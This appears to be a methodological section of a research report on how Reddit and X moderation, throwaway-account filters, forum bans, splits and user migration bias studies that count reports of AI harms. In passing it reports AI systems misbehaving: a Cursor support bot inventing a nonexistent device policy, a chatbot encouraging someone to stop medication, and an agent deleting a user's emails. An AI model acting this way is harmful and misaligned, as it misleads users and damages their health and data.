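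The removal rate also changes when moderation tools change. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) examines an archive with almost no removed posts until 2015, when it says AutoModerator arrived. Between 2016 and 2020, removals were roughly three to four times the 2015 level, with no matching jump in total posts. The paper attributes the rise to moderators gaining the means to act on violations that were already occurring. That is plausible, but moderators were removing some posts by hand before 2015, so the near-zero figure may partly reflect how the archive recorded removals. Under either explanation, a researcher who used removals to measure bad behaviour would wrongly conclude that Reddit's users became much worse in 2015. The move from AutoModerator to Rules Hub could cause a similar break in counts of AI harms.

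### Filters on new accounts

Moderators often post a comment explaining why a post was removed. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) collected 11.8 million of these explanations from 2021 to 2025. Bots wrote 10.2 million of them, and these were about the user's account far more often than about harmful or illegal content. About 5.6 million (55%) concerned accounts that were too new, lacked verification, or had too little karma, the score users build up when others upvote their contributions. About 51,500 (0.5%) concerned harmful or illegal content.

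The collection misses the many posts that moderators remove without explanation, as well as explanations from bots whose usernames don't contain "bot" or "auto". The messages about accounts came from just 2,715 of the 51,738 subreddits in which bots left explanations. A minority of forums seem to use account filters heavily, so the filters' effect on a study depends on which forums it covers.

Where these filters exist, they most affect throwaway accounts, which people create for a single purpose and keep separate from their main identity. Guo and Caine cite earlier research in which 96.3% of throwaway accounts were used three times or fewer. People use them to discuss secrets and sensitive subjects such as mental health more freely than they can under their usual name. A man who wants to describe how a chatbot encouraged him to stop taking his medication has good reason to open one, but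 the new account will have no karma or history, which is what the filters check for.

Guo and Caine tested whether posts and comments from throwaway accounts are removed more often. They compared 36,514 log entries from 340 subreddits, dated July to October 2019, with 527,763 items that had stayed up. Content from throwaway accounts was more likely to have been removed. Guo and Caine conclude that this content breaks rules more often and that moderators otherwise treat it like anyone else's. But a new account can break a rule on account age just by posting, so the higher removal rate may not mean that throwaway posts are worse. The data also predate today's chatbots and include many forums on cryptocurrency, politics and sex, so they provide little evidence about how support forums treat people in distress.

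Filtering out posts from throwaway accounts can change which harms look most common, even if the filter ignores what the posts are about. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about emotional dependence on a chatbot, 40% of them from throwaway accounts, and 1,000 posts about faulty code, 5% of them from throwaway accounts. If a filter removes 80% of throwaway posts and nothing else, 680 posts about dependence and 960 about faulty code remain. Faulty code then looks 41% more common than dependence, although people posted about both equally often.

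Removing a post can also prevent later ones. Zhou and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to "self-censor", which they defined as a steeper fall in posting than almost all users show in an ordinary month. The average probability was 0.145 after a removal for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after one for bad formatting. It was lower when a bot removed the post than when a human did, but bots and humans handle different cases, so the difference may not be due to who removed it. Most throwaway accounts post only a few times, so a single removal may end the person's attempt to post.

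### Mistakes and disagreements

Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 subreddits over five years, up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the actions. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a human last, the human had directly approved what the bot had removed.

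Many of these errors came from word filters. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a rule against discussing transgender topics matched the abbreviation "tren", which also appears in "trends" and "trenches". Filters for drug names or words about self-harm could similarly remove posts about chatbots that give bad medical advice.

Moderators disagreed most consistently about suicide. It accounted for 1.5% of the disputed cases that had a stated reason and almost none of the undisputed ones, so nearly every removal or approval on the subject drew an opposing decision. Whether a post about a chatbot and suicide stays up may depend on which moderator reviews it. The 24 subreddits are mostly political and controversial, and all chose to publish their logs, so the one-in-seven figure may not hold for forums about software or grief. The pattern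 for suicide is easier to generalise, because the difficulty lies in judging what a writer intends.

A moderator who restores a mistakenly removed post does not fully undo the removal. Reddit ranks posts partly by age, so a post approved after nine hours is ranked as nine hours old, and fewer people will vote on it or reply to it. A team with too few volunteers may never review a removed post.

Moderators may also remove criticism of themselves. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, because they were measuring public opinion of moderators and feared that negative posts would be missing. They collected 263,657 removed items from 100 randomly chosen subreddits in 2017 and 2018. In the average subreddit, moderators removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for every one that did.

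Posts that mention the moderators make up only about 1 in 103 removals, but whether moderators remove them more often than other posts depends on how common they are. If 1% of all posts mention the moderators, 1 in 103 is about what neutral treatment would produce. If only 0.1% do, moderators are removing them at about ten times the usual rate. The researchers captured posts before removal through Pushshift, so their sample would also miss any posts that an AutoModerator rule blocked on arrival for containing the word "mods". The finding is reassuring for the researchers' own purpose, since adding the removed posts would barely have changed their totals, but it is weaker evidence that forums about AI tolerate complaints.

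### What a toxicity filter does to a conversation

Volunteer moderators follow local rules, but platforms also use software that scores how abusive a text is. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) tested whether deleting the most abusive posts changes the mix of topics, using 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American Twitter users.

They gave each tweet a toxicity score between 0 and 1 with Google's Perspective API, a tool whose score roughly corresponds to the share of people who would find the message toxic. A language model then turned every tweet into a list of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings received similar numbers. This makes each tweet a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and the whole sample a cloud of points. The researchers removed the tweets above a chosen toxicity score and measured how far the cloud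 had changed. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two clouds with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is

$$D = \frac{d^{T}\bar{S}^{-1}d}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{\det\bar{S}}{\sqrt{\det S_1\,\det S_2}}\right)$$

The vector $d$ is the difference between the cloud's centres before and after removal. The matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ describe the cloud's spread in each direction before and after removal, and $\bar{S}$ is their average. The first term grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second grows when the range of meanings narrows, widens or changes shape. Both are zero if removal changes nothing.

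The distance has no natural unit, so Habibi and colleagues compared the effects of different ways of deleting tweets. Deleting every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3% of the sample, changed the cloud as much as deleting 4 randomly chosen topics out of the 67 into which a separate program had sorted the tweets. Those four topics contained about 6% of the tweets, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 random draws. Deleting as many tweets at random as the toxicity threshold removed left the cloud practically unchanged. About 96% of the change from removing toxic tweets came from the term for spread, and other results in the paper show that the cloud contracted, so the surviving conversation covered a narrower range of meanings.

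To test whether the distortion came only from the loss of swear words, the researchers had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets politely while keeping their message. This reduced the distortion, which indicates that deletion had also removed opinions and topics. Insults against politicians lost the most tweets, and discussions of racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement also lost many.

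The researchers only simulated deleting these tweets, and they left out how users would have reacted to real deletions. They collected the tweets in early 2022, after Twitter's own moderators had removed some tweets and before Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed most of those moderators. The figure of 4 in 67 therefore does not describe X today, and the tweets were about politics, not AI.

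The same mechanism should still apply wherever people write more angrily about some subjects than others. *ChatGPT GPT-4o users are raging at OpenAI on Reddit right now* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) describes a post whose title cursed OpenAI, its chief executive and everyone responsible. It was one of the most upvoted posts in r/ChatGPTcomplaints as the company prepared to retire the model GPT-4o. A strict toxicity filter would probably remove that post and keep a calm one about an invented citation, so complaints about lost companions would appear rarer than they are. If someone posts a chatbot's racist answer to show what the system produced, the software also scores the chatbot's words as the complainant's own.

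### Rules in forums about AI

Some forums about AI ban the posts that a researcher of mental health harms would look for. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, people write about romantic relationships with chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025), the first large computational study of the forum, calls it Reddit's primary AI companion community, which had more than 27,000 members. The forum's Rule 8 prohibits discussion of whether chatbots are sentient or conscious. According to The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), members voted for the rule, which also covers posts that their chatbots write. Members are supposed to report offending posts instead of replying, so that moderators can delete them and ban the people who posted them. A member told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the rule followed early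 trouble over claims some members made about their AI.

The Justice argues that the rule creates an echo chamber. Members may see it more as a way to keep a support group usable, and it could even protect people who would be unsettled by discussions of chatbot consciousness. Whatever the motive, the rule keeps out the most explicit statements of the belief that a chatbot is conscious, which can be part of a delusion. A low count of these statements in the forum would therefore reflect the moderators' enforcement of Rule 8, and wouldn't show how common the belief is among members. Researchers can still learn a great deal from the forum about what members do discuss, such as how relationships begin or what happens after a model update.

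Some moderators ban users. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that r/accelerate, a forum for people who welcome rapid progress in AI, had quietly banned more than 100 users. These users believed they had made an incredible discovery with a chatbot's help, or had created or become a god. A ban also keeps their later posts off the forum, including any account of how they recovered or got worse.

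The announcement is still useful because the moderators had read posts that nobody else could see. They reported a rise in one month, but their count may include people who were joking or role-playing, since nobody examined the users, and a team that has started to watch for such posts will find more of them. Even so, the announcement supports the claim that these cases exist, and it suggests that asking moderators what they remove could recover some of the missing evidence.

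Moderators also sometimes gather all posts on a busy subject into a single discussion, called a megathread, where each complaint becomes a comment instead of a post. A single thread can hold many complaints. When OpenAI held a question-and-answer session about GPT-5.1 on r/OpenAI, The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical and many about the company's safety controls. A study that collects only posts would record that thread as one item. Counting comments instead would overstate the number of people reporting harm, because not every comment describes a harm and some users write several. Megathreads can also distort trends. If a forum starts directing complaints to a megathread in March, the number of complaint posts will fall in March even if the product has not changed.

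Rules against AI-generated content may also lead moderators to remove reports of AI harms. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that concerns about quality and authenticity motivate subreddits' restrictions on AI-generated content. A person reporting a harm may paste in a long chatbot passage as proof or ask a chatbot to correct the post's English, and a moderator could see either as a violation. The people most likely to need help with their English are already underrepresented in Reddit data, and these removals could make that worse.

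### Forums that belong to the company

A company can decide which complaints are suitable for its own website. OpenAI runs a forum for developers who build on its models. A user in the thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* quoted a notice that the forum is not for discussing the ChatGPT app. The notice warns that topics about the app's voice mode, plans or interface "will be hidden", and that the poster's account may be silenced or suspended. It directs people who need help with ChatGPT to the company's help site, where their complaints are private.

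A developer forum has an ordinary reason to stay on topic, and the thread's existence shows that some complaints got through. In another thread, *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users*, a user alleges that the automatic filter rejected a post about transparency, but one person's account does not establish that the filter targets criticism. The notice alone makes the forum a poor place to count harms to ordinary users, because it excludes them by design.

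Ownership is harder to establish on Reddit, as a case from April 2025 shows. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, began logging out users who switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot called "Sam" explained the logouts by citing a new policy that did not exist, which allowed only one device per subscription. The user posted about the problem in r/cursor, where other users believed the policy was real and several said they were cancelling. Moderators then locked the thread and removed the original post (*Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar*, Creative Collaboration, 2025).

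The removal looks bad because it hid the first report of a harm in a forum devoted to the product. The article does not establish whether any of the moderators worked for the company or why they removed the thread. A moderator might have had an innocent reason, knowing that the policy described in the thread did not exist and removing the thread as false. Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell later posted on Reddit to acknowledge the support bot's incorrect answer.

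The story survived because the user had also posted it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and it reached the press from there (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1039*, cites three news reports but not the removed Reddit post. The entry's incident date is 19 April, the day Fortune published its article, although the trouble had begun by the Monday of that week. If a harm in a less newsworthy product had been reported only in the product's own subreddit and removed there, it would have left neither a post nor a database entry.

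X has the same owner as the chatbot Grok, so the company could remove posts about Grok's failures, or protect them from removal, more readily than posts about a rival. No published study seems to compare how X treats the two kinds of post. A researcher could do so by collecting posts about Grok and ChatGPT within minutes of their appearance and checking a week later which were gone, comparing posts of similar toxicity from accounts of similar age. Until someone does, the share of X complaints that concern Grok is weak evidence of how Grok compares with its competitors, though the lack of a study is no evidence that X interferes.

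### What removal improves

Much of what moderators remove would make the evidence worse if it stayed up. Zhou and colleagues classified about 538,000 of the moderators' removal explanations as being about spam or scams, and Alipour and colleagues found that moderators seldom dispute such removals. Ye and colleagues give the example of a comment in r/minecraft that told readers to contact a "cybersupport" account on Instagram. These advertisements target people who have just lost an account or money and use the victims' vocabulary, so a program searching for reports of AI scams could easily mistake the advertisements for reports.

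Moderation can make the remaining posts much more reliable. Suppose that 1,000 posts match a search and 700 describe real harms. If moderators remove 200 of the 300 false posts and 100 of the real ones, 600 of the remaining 700 posts are real. The share of real reports rises from 70% to 86%, but the researcher loses one real report in seven. The remaining posts are much better evidence that a harm exists. Whether they are also better for comparing harms depends on whether the 100 lost reports resemble the 600 that stayed.

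Moderators are also among the few people who check whether a post is machine-made, which the large studies of AI harms mostly don't do. 404 Media reported in *Reddit's 'Interesting as Fuck' Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting* that moderators removed an AI-generated video of a parrot after it had collected thousands of upvotes. They applied the forum's rule that posts must be interesting. Removing a post this late takes it out of an archive, but people have already seen it and may have reacted to it.

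Duplicates need more care. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were right to merge the many posts about one agent that deleted one user's emails, and a moderator who removes such reposts does the same thing earlier. But in the Cursor logouts, every user who lost a session was a separate case with the same cause. If a moderator closes forty threads about those logouts as duplicates, a researcher counting incidents gets a cleaner list, but one counting affected people misses thirty-nine of them.

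## What happens to the counts when users leave or a community splits?

Forums close, split and empty out, and their members may keep having trouble with AI systems and writing about it in places the researcher does not cover. In the formula for the expected count, this migration changes $p_{\text{cover}}$, the chance that a surviving post is somewhere the study collects from. It often lowers $p_{\text{post}}$ too, because some people stop writing when they lose their forum.

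Most studies collect posts from a fixed list of places, such as a set of subreddits, a hashtag or a single platform. When users move, the effect on the counts depends on whether the researcher chose the list before or after the move.

| Movement | List chosen before it | List chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| A forum closes and its users scatter to existing forums | The count falls only by what those users no longer write | The closed forum is missing from the past too, so the count rises when its users arrive elsewhere |
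| A forum splits and some users found a new one | The count falls, because the new forum is not on the list | The count is right if both forums are on the list, and rises if only the new one is |
| Users change platform | The count falls on the old platform | The count falls on the old platform and rises on the new one |

Lists chosen early therefore tend to produce false declines, and lists chosen late tend to produce false increases. The size of the error depends on how many people reappear elsewhere and how much they write there.

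### After Reddit closes a forum

No one seems to have studied the closure of a forum about AI, so the best evidence comes from forums about politics, misogyny, drugs and suicide. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 25 moderation interventions between 2015 and 2023. Fifteen were plain bans of a subreddit, two were bans after which users moved to another site, six were quarantines (Reddit hides a forum behind a warning and makes it harder to find), and two were rounds of post removal. For each intervention, they compared the three months before with the three months after, including only users who had written at least ten messages in the forum in the earlier period.

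The 15 plain bans affected about 24,900 regulars, counting people once for each banned forum they frequented. About 18,600 of them, or 75%, posted elsewhere on Reddit in the next three months, though this share varied widely.

| Banned subreddit | Regulars before the ban | Posting elsewhere on Reddit after it | Change in regulars' comments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (2020) | 7,153 | 6,324 (88%) | +1% |
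| r/Incels (2017) | 2,862 | 2,008 (70%) | −33% |
| r/GenderCritical (2020) | 685 | 410 (60%) | −23% |
| r/SanctionedSuicide (2018) | 583 | 311 (53%) | −63% |
| r/DarkNetMarkets (2018) | 913 | 394 (43%) | −86% |

The ban of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing political forum, matters most for anyone who counts posts. Nearly nine in ten of its regulars stayed on Reddit. In the three months before the ban they had written 866,000 comments in the forum, but afterwards their output elsewhere on Reddit grew by less than 8,000. The conversation they used to have in the forum had either stopped or left Reddit.

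Almost half the regulars of r/SanctionedSuicide stopped posting on Reddit after the ban. People who use a chatbot in a mental health crisis might also stop posting if their forum closed, but one forum with fewer than 600 regulars is weak evidence for that.

Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Users chosen because they were active in one three-month period will on average be less active in the next, because some of them were only having a busy spell. The dataset gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In r/Ask_Reddit, which stayed open while moderators removed some posts, the number of active regulars fell by 20%, and in r/science it fell by 25%. These figures can't simply be subtracted from the figures for bans, because they cover activity within the same forum, while the figures for bans cover activity on the rest of Reddit.

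Reddit's largest closure came in June 2020, when it banned about 2,000 subreddits at once in what became known as the Great Ban. Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, followed 16,540 people who had been active in 15 of them. Over the next seven months, 14.9% posted no comment anywhere on Reddit, and 26.9% posted none in the last three of those months. The group's comments outside the banned forums fell from 8.2 million in the seven months before the ban to 5.6 million in the seven months after. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from people leaving for other reasons. Still, the gap between 14.9% and 26.9% means that a researcher who checks soon after a closure will find many people who are about to leave.

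The people who left also differed from those who stayed. Tessa and colleagues could predict who would leave from their behaviour before the ban, and past activity was the most useful predictor. The posts that disappear after a closure are therefore not a random fifth or quarter of the total.

Some banned communities rebuild elsewhere. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate in 2015 and r/greatawakening, a forum for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, in 2018, members recreated both on Voat, a site modelled on Reddit. Cerulli and colleagues matched usernames across the two sites and found 533 of r/greatawakening's 4,550 regulars on Voat. This group wrote 16,344 comments there in three months, down from 56,780 in the old forum. The 991 matched users of r/fatpeoplehate wrote about a third as much as before. These figures leave out anyone who chose a new name on Voat, so they undercount the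 people who moved.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving, and the language of r/The_Donald's users became more hostile. Because a community can shrink and change character when it moves, even researchers who find the new site can't simply treat its counts as a continuation of the old ones.

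Users can also leave well before a forum closes. r/The_Donald had 22,410 regulars when Reddit quarantined it in June 2019 and 2,797 when Reddit banned it a year later. A researcher watching it for signs of some harm would have recorded a steep fall over that year, even though the forum was still open.

### Forums about AI divide

Reddit has many forums about AI companions, and some look like offshoots of others. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) searched Reddit for terms such as "replika" and "ai_girlfriend", found 72 candidate subreddits, and downloaded their full histories in August 2025. After heavy filtering, about 3,300 posts remained in which people described their own romantic involvement with an AI. Two forums, r/replika and r/CharacterAI, supplied 83% of these posts, and the rest came from 22 others.

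The names of the smaller forums suggest why people left the larger ones. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, had r/CharacterAIrunaways, r/CharacterAICritics and r/Characteraipositivity. Users of the companion app Replika had r/ReplikaRefuge, r/Replika_uncensored and r/ReplikaLovers. In all three Replika forums, the earliest posts of the kind Chang and colleagues were looking for date from 16 to 24 February 2023, the month Replika withdrew erotic role-play. The forums may have been founded earlier, but first matching posts in all three within nine days are unlikely to be a coincidence. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites a case study of this episode in which users treated the change as the death of their companion.

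This kind of split sorts people by opinion. The users angriest at the product move to the refuge forum and the satisfied ones stay, or the reverse if the main forum's moderators welcome complaints. If the angriest users left, a study of r/replika alone would record a fall in complaints after February 2023, while a study of the refuge alone would find that almost all users had been harmed.

Splits may also have affected Chang and colleagues' main finding, that discussion shifted over the years from happy relationships towards platform rules, technical faults and consequences in people's lives. Their 24 forums do not include the large companion forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. If people in happy relationships increasingly posted there, posts in the 24 forums would have become more negative even if users as a whole had not. This is an inference, and the shift could equally be real, since the apps tightened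 their rules in those years. Adding r/MyBoyfriendIsAI to the data would settle much of the question.

Bans on individual users have a similar effect. 404 Media reported that moderators of r/accelerate banned people for their delusions, and those people had to post somewhere else or stop. They would probably have been welcome in forums such as r/ArtificialSentience or r/AIPsychosisRecovery, both of which Rowe and colleagues used to build their first sample. A rise in posts there could come from more delusions or from stricter moderators elsewhere.

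The number of forums also makes counting difficult. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, scraped 260 subreddits, and the quotations in its final dataset came from 59 of them. Few research teams check that many places, and a study limited to the five best-known forums will miss whatever members say elsewhere after they leave.

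### When users change platform

In June 2023 thousands of subreddits went private to protest the prices Reddit had set for access to its data. Many reopened after two days, but others stayed shut for weeks. Outsiders cannot read a private forum, so a researcher collecting at the time would have recorded no posts there. If a forum receives 30 harm posts a day in both 2023 and 2024 but goes private for 10 days in June 2023, the researcher will count 600 posts for that month and 900 for June 2024. That 50% increase comes entirely from the protest. The researcher can correct for it by treating the closed days as missing and dividing by the 20 days the forum was open. This works only if the researcher knows the dates, and it does not account for posts lost because people left for good.

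The protest also changed what some forums were about. For a time, the moderators of r/pics, one of Reddit's largest forums, allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. The number of posts would not have revealed the change, and a study of AI-generated images in the forum would have found that they had suddenly almost disappeared.

People have also left X in waves, many of them for Bluesky, a similar site. The largest wave followed the US presidential election of November 2024. Shaffer Shane and colleagues began counting AI misbehaviour on X almost a year later, so that wave cannot explain the growth they found. People who left X during the five-month study would have lowered the later counts and made the growth look smaller than it was.

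Migration can distort the mix of harms more, because the people who left X were not a cross-section of its users. Suppose 1,000 people a month complain about AI on X, 600 of them programmers complaining about misbehaving agents and 400 of them artists complaining that a model has imitated their work. If half the artists move to Bluesky, artists' share of the complaints on X falls from 40% to 25%, even though all of them are still complaining. The direction of this shift is realistic, since academics, journalists and artists seem to have been prominent among those who moved, while software developers remain plentiful on X.

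Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of what people on X and on Bluesky write about AI harms, so the size of any difference is unknown. To make one, a researcher could run the same search terms on both sites over the same weeks, divide each count by the total number of posts on that site, and have people label a sample from each. The division would correct for X being far larger, and the labelling would help because the same words may mark a complaint on one site and a joke on the other.

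### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of one model produced the clearest burst of grief in Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data, and people expressed that grief in many places. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event | Where people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days | |
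| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it, and OpenAI restores GPT-4o within days | r/ChatGPT, and #keep4o on X |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive conversations may switch to another model midway | |
| November 2025 | OpenAI answers questions about GPT-5.1 | One thread in r/OpenAI |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the final retirement | r/ChatGPTcomplaints |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, r/4oforever, and #keep4o on X |

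The day after GPT-5 came out, the programmer Simon Willison found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint on r/ChatGPT (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). By the time GPT-4o was withdrawn a second time, the protest that reached the press was in r/ChatGPTcomplaints, as Creative Collaboration reported on 2 February. This suggests that part of the complaining had moved from the general forum to a specialised one, although two press accounts are not enough to measure the shift.

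Other people moved to places that are harder for researchers to study. *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that thousands of users had gathered in r/4oforever, an invitation-only subreddit. Rowe and colleagues' crawl of public Reddit pages would not contain its posts. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user started a thread called *Closing User Feedback Posts Isn’t a Solution* to complain about the closing of feedback threads, which sent people to customer support or to Discord, a chat service whose messages are much harder to find.

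The number of people affected is also uncertain. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated about 100,000 people from this figure by assuming 100 million daily users, and the total would be proportionally higher if there were more. The estimate also leaves out anyone who had stopped using GPT-4o during the autumn, when some of their conversations were already going to other models.

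Three subreddits, r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT, supplied more than half of the 8,477 grief posts that Rowe and colleagues found. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X that carried the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The two numbers measure different things, since many posts under the hashtag argue about company policy and one person may have written dozens. But a study limited to Reddit missed a large part of this episode. The hashtag also has a start date and is used only by people who know about it, so Wu's collection leaves out people who grieved without using it. Wu notes that it also lacks deleted posts and posts from protected or deactivated accounts.

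Rowe and colleagues do not include r/MyBoyfriendIsAI among the three forums they name, although it had grown to about 48,000 members around the time of the retirement and Gizmodo reported that its users took the retirement particularly hard. The 50-word minimum that Rowe and colleagues set may be one reason. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that pictures of couples were prominent among the forum's most viewed posts, and a last portrait of an AI partner posted with a single line of farewell would be too short to count.

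The counts become harder to interpret after February. Tangermann quotes a Reddit user who said they were ending their subscription because GPT-4o was gone. People who cancel have little reason to keep visiting ChatGPT forums, and if they switch to another companion app, any later complaints will appear in that app's forum. A fall in grief posts during the spring of 2026 could therefore mean that people recovered or that they moved to another product.

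### A 43% increase that never happened

Movement between forums can distort counts the most when researchers choose their forums at the end of the period they study. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about AI harms on Reddit every month for 18 months. In the early months, 300 of each month's posts appear in forums that later close, and the users of those forums then move to surviving ones. A researcher who lists forums in the last month can choose only from the survivors. That researcher counts 700 posts a month early on and 1,000 a month later, an increase of 43%, although the true number never changed.

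The size of the error depends on two quantities. Let $m$ be the share of early posts in forums that later close, and $r$ the share of that output which reappears in the surviving forums. The false increase is then

$$g = \frac{m\,r}{1-m}$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $r = 1$, this gives the 43%. If only 75% of the output reappears, roughly the share of regulars who went on posting after the 15 bans, the false increase is 32%. If the conversation mostly stops, as it seems to have for r/ChapoTrapHouse, both $r$ and the error are close to zero. Closures of this size can therefore produce a false increase of at most 43% when their users bring no new posters with them.

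In the Reddit study, Rowe and colleagues chose subreddits by their harm share in May and June 2026, the last two months of the data. They also required at least 60 posts of sufficient length in those months, so a forum that had closed or gone quiet by then could not qualify. They interpret the steady monthly rise in harm posts as a sign of wider use and awareness of AI and of more harm. Judging from their method, some of the rise may come from the choice of forums, which they do not discuss among their limitations. Nobody has measured how many posts about AI harms were in forums that disappeared before May 2026, so the error could be anywhere from negligible to large.

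Choosing forums because they end with a high share of harm posts adds a further bias, even when no forum closes. Suppose 100 forums each have 1,000 posts a month, and each month a random half of them have 15% harm posts and the other half have 5%, so the average is always 10%. A researcher who keeps the 50 forums with the highest share in the final month will count 7,500 harm posts in that month, but only about 5,000 in each earlier month. The count rises by 50% only because of how the forums were chosen. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, though here it appears in the months before the selection rather than after it.

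Splits make this worse. Suppose a general forum has 20,000 posts a month and 1,000 of them, or 5%, describe harms, which is too small a share for a researcher to include the forum. Some members then start a forum for complaints, and 600 of the 1,000 posts move there. They make up most of the new forum's content, so the researcher includes it. The researcher's count of harm posts rises from zero to 600, although the number of people complaining has not changed. r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTcomplaints do not fit this example exactly, because Rowe and colleagues included both, but smaller pairs may.

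Rowe and colleagues ranked forums for selection during unusually bad months for Character.AI users. The app phased out its older chat models in April and May 2026, and the researchers saw a small spike of grief posts follow. Forums about the app may therefore have entered the list with a harm share above their normal level, which would make the series rise too much towards the end.

Neither inference casts doubt on the two large bursts of grief, because choosing forums in May 2026 cannot create an earlier spike that fades within weeks. That choice could make the bursts look too small if some forums filled with mourners and then fell silent before May. The study also plots each subject as a share of all harm posts, which removes growth common to every subject. But if the forums that closed were mostly about companions, the early share of grief posts would still be too low.

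Rowe and colleagues could easily test whether temporary swings pushed forums onto the list by continuing the same series on the same 1,000 subreddits for a few months after June 2026. If the swings did, the share of harm posts should fall back from July onwards. A series that stayed level or kept rising would be evidence against this, though it wouldn't cover forums that had already closed.

### Choosing forums and following accounts

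The simplest fix is to choose the forums at the start of the study. In the example with 1,000 posts a month, a list made in the first month includes both the forums that later close and those that survive, so the count stays at 1,000. But if users start a new subreddit after the study begins and the 300 posts move there, the researcher records a fall to 700. New products also bring new forums, and a list from January 2025 would miss communities around agents that appeared a year later. Regression to the mean can also lower the count, since forums with unusually many complaints in the first month will probably have fewer later.

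A better version reapplies the same rule every month. The researcher ranks all active forums, picks those that meet the standard, and counts their posts. Forums that open or close during the study then count only in the months when they were open. This requires copies of Reddit from every month, including forums that have since vanished. A fixed cut-off, such as every forum where at least 2% of posts describe a harm, lets the list grow when harms spread to more communities, whereas a fixed number of forums does not. Both leave out complaints in forums where they are rare, so the count falls when users move from a specialised forum to a general one, even if they complain just as often. Sampling posts from the forums that did not qualify shows how much the list is missing.

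Researchers can also follow people. They draw a panel of accounts at the start and record what each one posts anywhere on the platform, so that a move from r/ChatGPT to r/ChatGPTcomplaints no longer matters. Cerulli and colleagues built their data on bans this way. The approach would improve studies of single events too. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses an interrupted time series to examine how r/MyBoyfriendIsAI changed when GPT-5 arrived. For a daily measure $y_t$, such as the average mood of posts, such a model has the form

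$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $t_0$ is 7 August 2025, $D_t$ is 0 before that day and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's random variation. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the sudden jump and $\beta_3$ the change in the slope. A jump can come from members who became sadder or from sad newcomers who joined that week. Running the same model on accounts that posted both before and after the release would separate the two.

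Panels have their own selection problem, which is serious for studying AI harms. Researchers usually require steady activity because an account that posts once cannot be followed over time. Tessa and colleagues kept only people who had commented in the banned forums in each of the seven months before the Great Ban, which reduced about 194,000 users to 16,828. Someone who opens a throwaway account to describe one frightening conversation with a chatbot would never enter such a panel. People also drop out, and no one who joins later is included. More than a quarter of the Great Ban group had dropped out by the final three months. A panel drawn in January 2025 would miss everyone who first tried an AI agent in 2026 and joined Reddit that year to complain about it. Drawing a new panel every few months and comparing the overlapping ones partly addresses these problems.

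Following an account to another platform is harder. The Voat figures depended on people keeping their usernames, and those who most want to hide a relationship with an AI have the most reason to change theirs. Linking accounts also builds a profile of a person who may have chosen different names on purpose. Cerulli and colleagues replaced all usernames with scrambled codes, which protects people in the published data but leaves open whether researchers should link accounts in mental health forums at all.

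The remaining option is to look for the successors of forums that close, shrink or change their rules. Farewell posts often name the new place, and a new forum that shares many authors with an old one is probably an offshoot. Cerulli and colleagues found some of their cases through r/reclassified, a subreddit that tracks new moderation actions on Reddit. Searching by name is quick but unreliable, since the terms that found r/ReplikaRefuge would not necessarily find r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Researchers also have to repeat the search throughout the study, because a search in 2026 cannot find a successor that opened and closed in 2025.

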